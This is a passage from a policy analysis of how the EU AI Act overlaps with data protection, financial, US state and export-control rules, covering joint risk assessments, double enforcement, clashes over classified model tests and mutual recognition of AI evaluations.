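If a city council uses the CV tool, data protection law will normally require it to assess the risks to applicants' personal data. The AI Act also requires it to assess the effects on their fundamental rights. The council can reuse the data protection assessment and add whatever is missing, such as how it will handle complaints. The instructions that the AI Act requires from the vendor should help with both. The two assessments cover the same subject but differ slightly in content, so a joint template would save more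 work than dropping either one.

Job applicants' rights under data protection law and the AI Act also overlap. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and gives people a right to information about them. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it mainly helps applicants when a recruiter made the final decision with the tool's advice.

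Banks get the broadest relief from duplicate rules. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system can meet most of the AI Act's quality management requirement by following the internal governance rules already in financial law. It must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Financial supervisors will normally check these systems, so the bank doesn't have to deal with an unfamiliar authority.

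A company can still face two investigations over the same facts. If the CV tool uses applicants' data unlawfully and discriminates against some of them, a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority could each impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in its 2022 *bpost* judgment that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims. The law must make this foreseeable, and the authorities must coordinate and keep the total penalty proportionate. These conditions limit double punishment, but the company still has to respond to both authorities.

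### When secrecy meets a request from Brussels

American secrecy rules could conflict more sharply with the AI Office's right to information. Suppose the National Security Agency tests the San Francisco developer's model, finds a serious weakness and shares the classified result with a few of the developer's cleared employees. The AI Office then asks the developer for every evaluation of the model's cyber abilities. The developer could be committing a crime in the United States if it hands over the classified result, and could face a large fine in the EU if it doesn't.

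No such case is publicly documented, but the June order could have led to one had it lasted longer. On its face, the order's ban on unlicensed foreign access to Fable 5 covered European officials who wanted to test the model. Commerce lifted the ban about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The developer could run its own unclassified tests for the same weakness and send those results to European officials, although even the choice of tests might reveal what the agency had found. It could also ask the US government to declassify a summary or share the result directly with European officials. The state laws avoid the problem by allowing developers to remove information from published documents to protect US national security. The AI Act requires European officials to keep business and security information confidential, but it has no general exception for another country's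 secrets.

### Whether hybrid rules avoid duplication

Alanoca and Lévesque wrote that their research shows hybrid regulation works better because it "breaks down silos and avoids duplication". Their article doesn't name the research, but they were probably referring to *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, which Alanoca wrote with colleagues other than Lévesque.

That paper builds a taxonomy and applies it to the AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order, China's measures on generative AI, and the Canadian and Brazilian bills. It sorts them by features such as whether they target technology or applications, whether they act before or after harm, and how governments enforce them. A taxonomy can show that a law combines several approaches, but finding out whether the combination works better requires evidence about results, such as harms prevented or hours spent on compliance. There was little to measure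 when the paper appeared in May 2025, because two of its five texts were bills, Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

The San Francisco developer's case gives the claim only partial support. The AI Act does connect the layers, because the developer's documentation helps the CV vendor meet its own duties. This is an advantage over regulating the hiring tool alone. But most of the repeated work in the example arises because several governments regulate the same layer for similar reasons. California, New York and Illinois all want reports about the same model. American chip controls and European hiring rules hardly duplicate each other, since they place different duties on different companies.

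A hybrid law can create more work for a company than a law that covers only one layer. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, it would have to assess the model for systemic risk and the tool for discrimination. Both assessments are useful, but better coordination between authorities would reduce repetition whether or not one law covered everything, as the states' clauses on federal incident reports already suggest.

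### Accepting another government's tests

Mutual recognition would let one authority rely on another's tests even if their laws differ. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment and medicines. The part on medicines lets each side rely on the other's inspections of drug factories, but it did not cover human medicines from every member state until 2019. Both sides already had compulsory inspections and similar manufacturing standards, neither of which exists for frontier models.

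Model tests are also hard to compare. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. With 50 attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A laboratory that gives a model one attempt at a task might report that it almost always fails, while a laboratory that gives it 50 attempts might report that it almost always succeeds. Results also depend on the model's tools and safeguards and on the testers' skill. Before the AI Office could rely on an American result, the EU and the United States would have to agree on how to run the test and how to tell whether a later update to the model had made the result obsolete.

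American cyber tests under the June order are classified, so the AI Office couldn't inspect the method. CAISI's tests are a better candidate, and CAISI has already published joint work with its British counterpart. But developers give CAISI access voluntarily, and one could withdraw it before a follow-up test that the AI Office needed.

Political trust is also weak. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) identifies the main barriers as unpredictable American policy, disagreement among EU states about China, and Washington's limited regard for allies' interests. The Trade and Technology Council, where the EU and the United States used to discuss AI risk, seems unlikely to return in its old form. Export controls are even harder to coordinate because EU states guard their power over national security. The two sides agreed on a common list of goods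 to keep from Russia after 2022, but they shared a clear aim there that they lack on China.

Calcara and Meyers recommend modest steps such as regular talks and joint risk assessments. They expect cooperation on standards and monitoring to matter more as AI spreads beyond hardware and as export controls become less effective. For model tests, officials could start by agreeing on a shared format for unclassified results. A developer would run the tests once and send the same file to Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, and each authority could still ask for more.

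Recognition could also begin unilaterally. Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would meet one of the bill's requirements if it had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A state could adopt such a clause without a treaty, but it would have to check that the rules covered every danger it cared about and accept that the EU might later change them.

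The AI Office would have more US tests or audits to recognise if Congress made them compulsory. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) describes a federal standard and closer ties to Europe as possible results of the November elections. The FRONTIER Act could provide for the audits, but European regulators would also want to know who chose the auditors and whether the regulators could read the reports.
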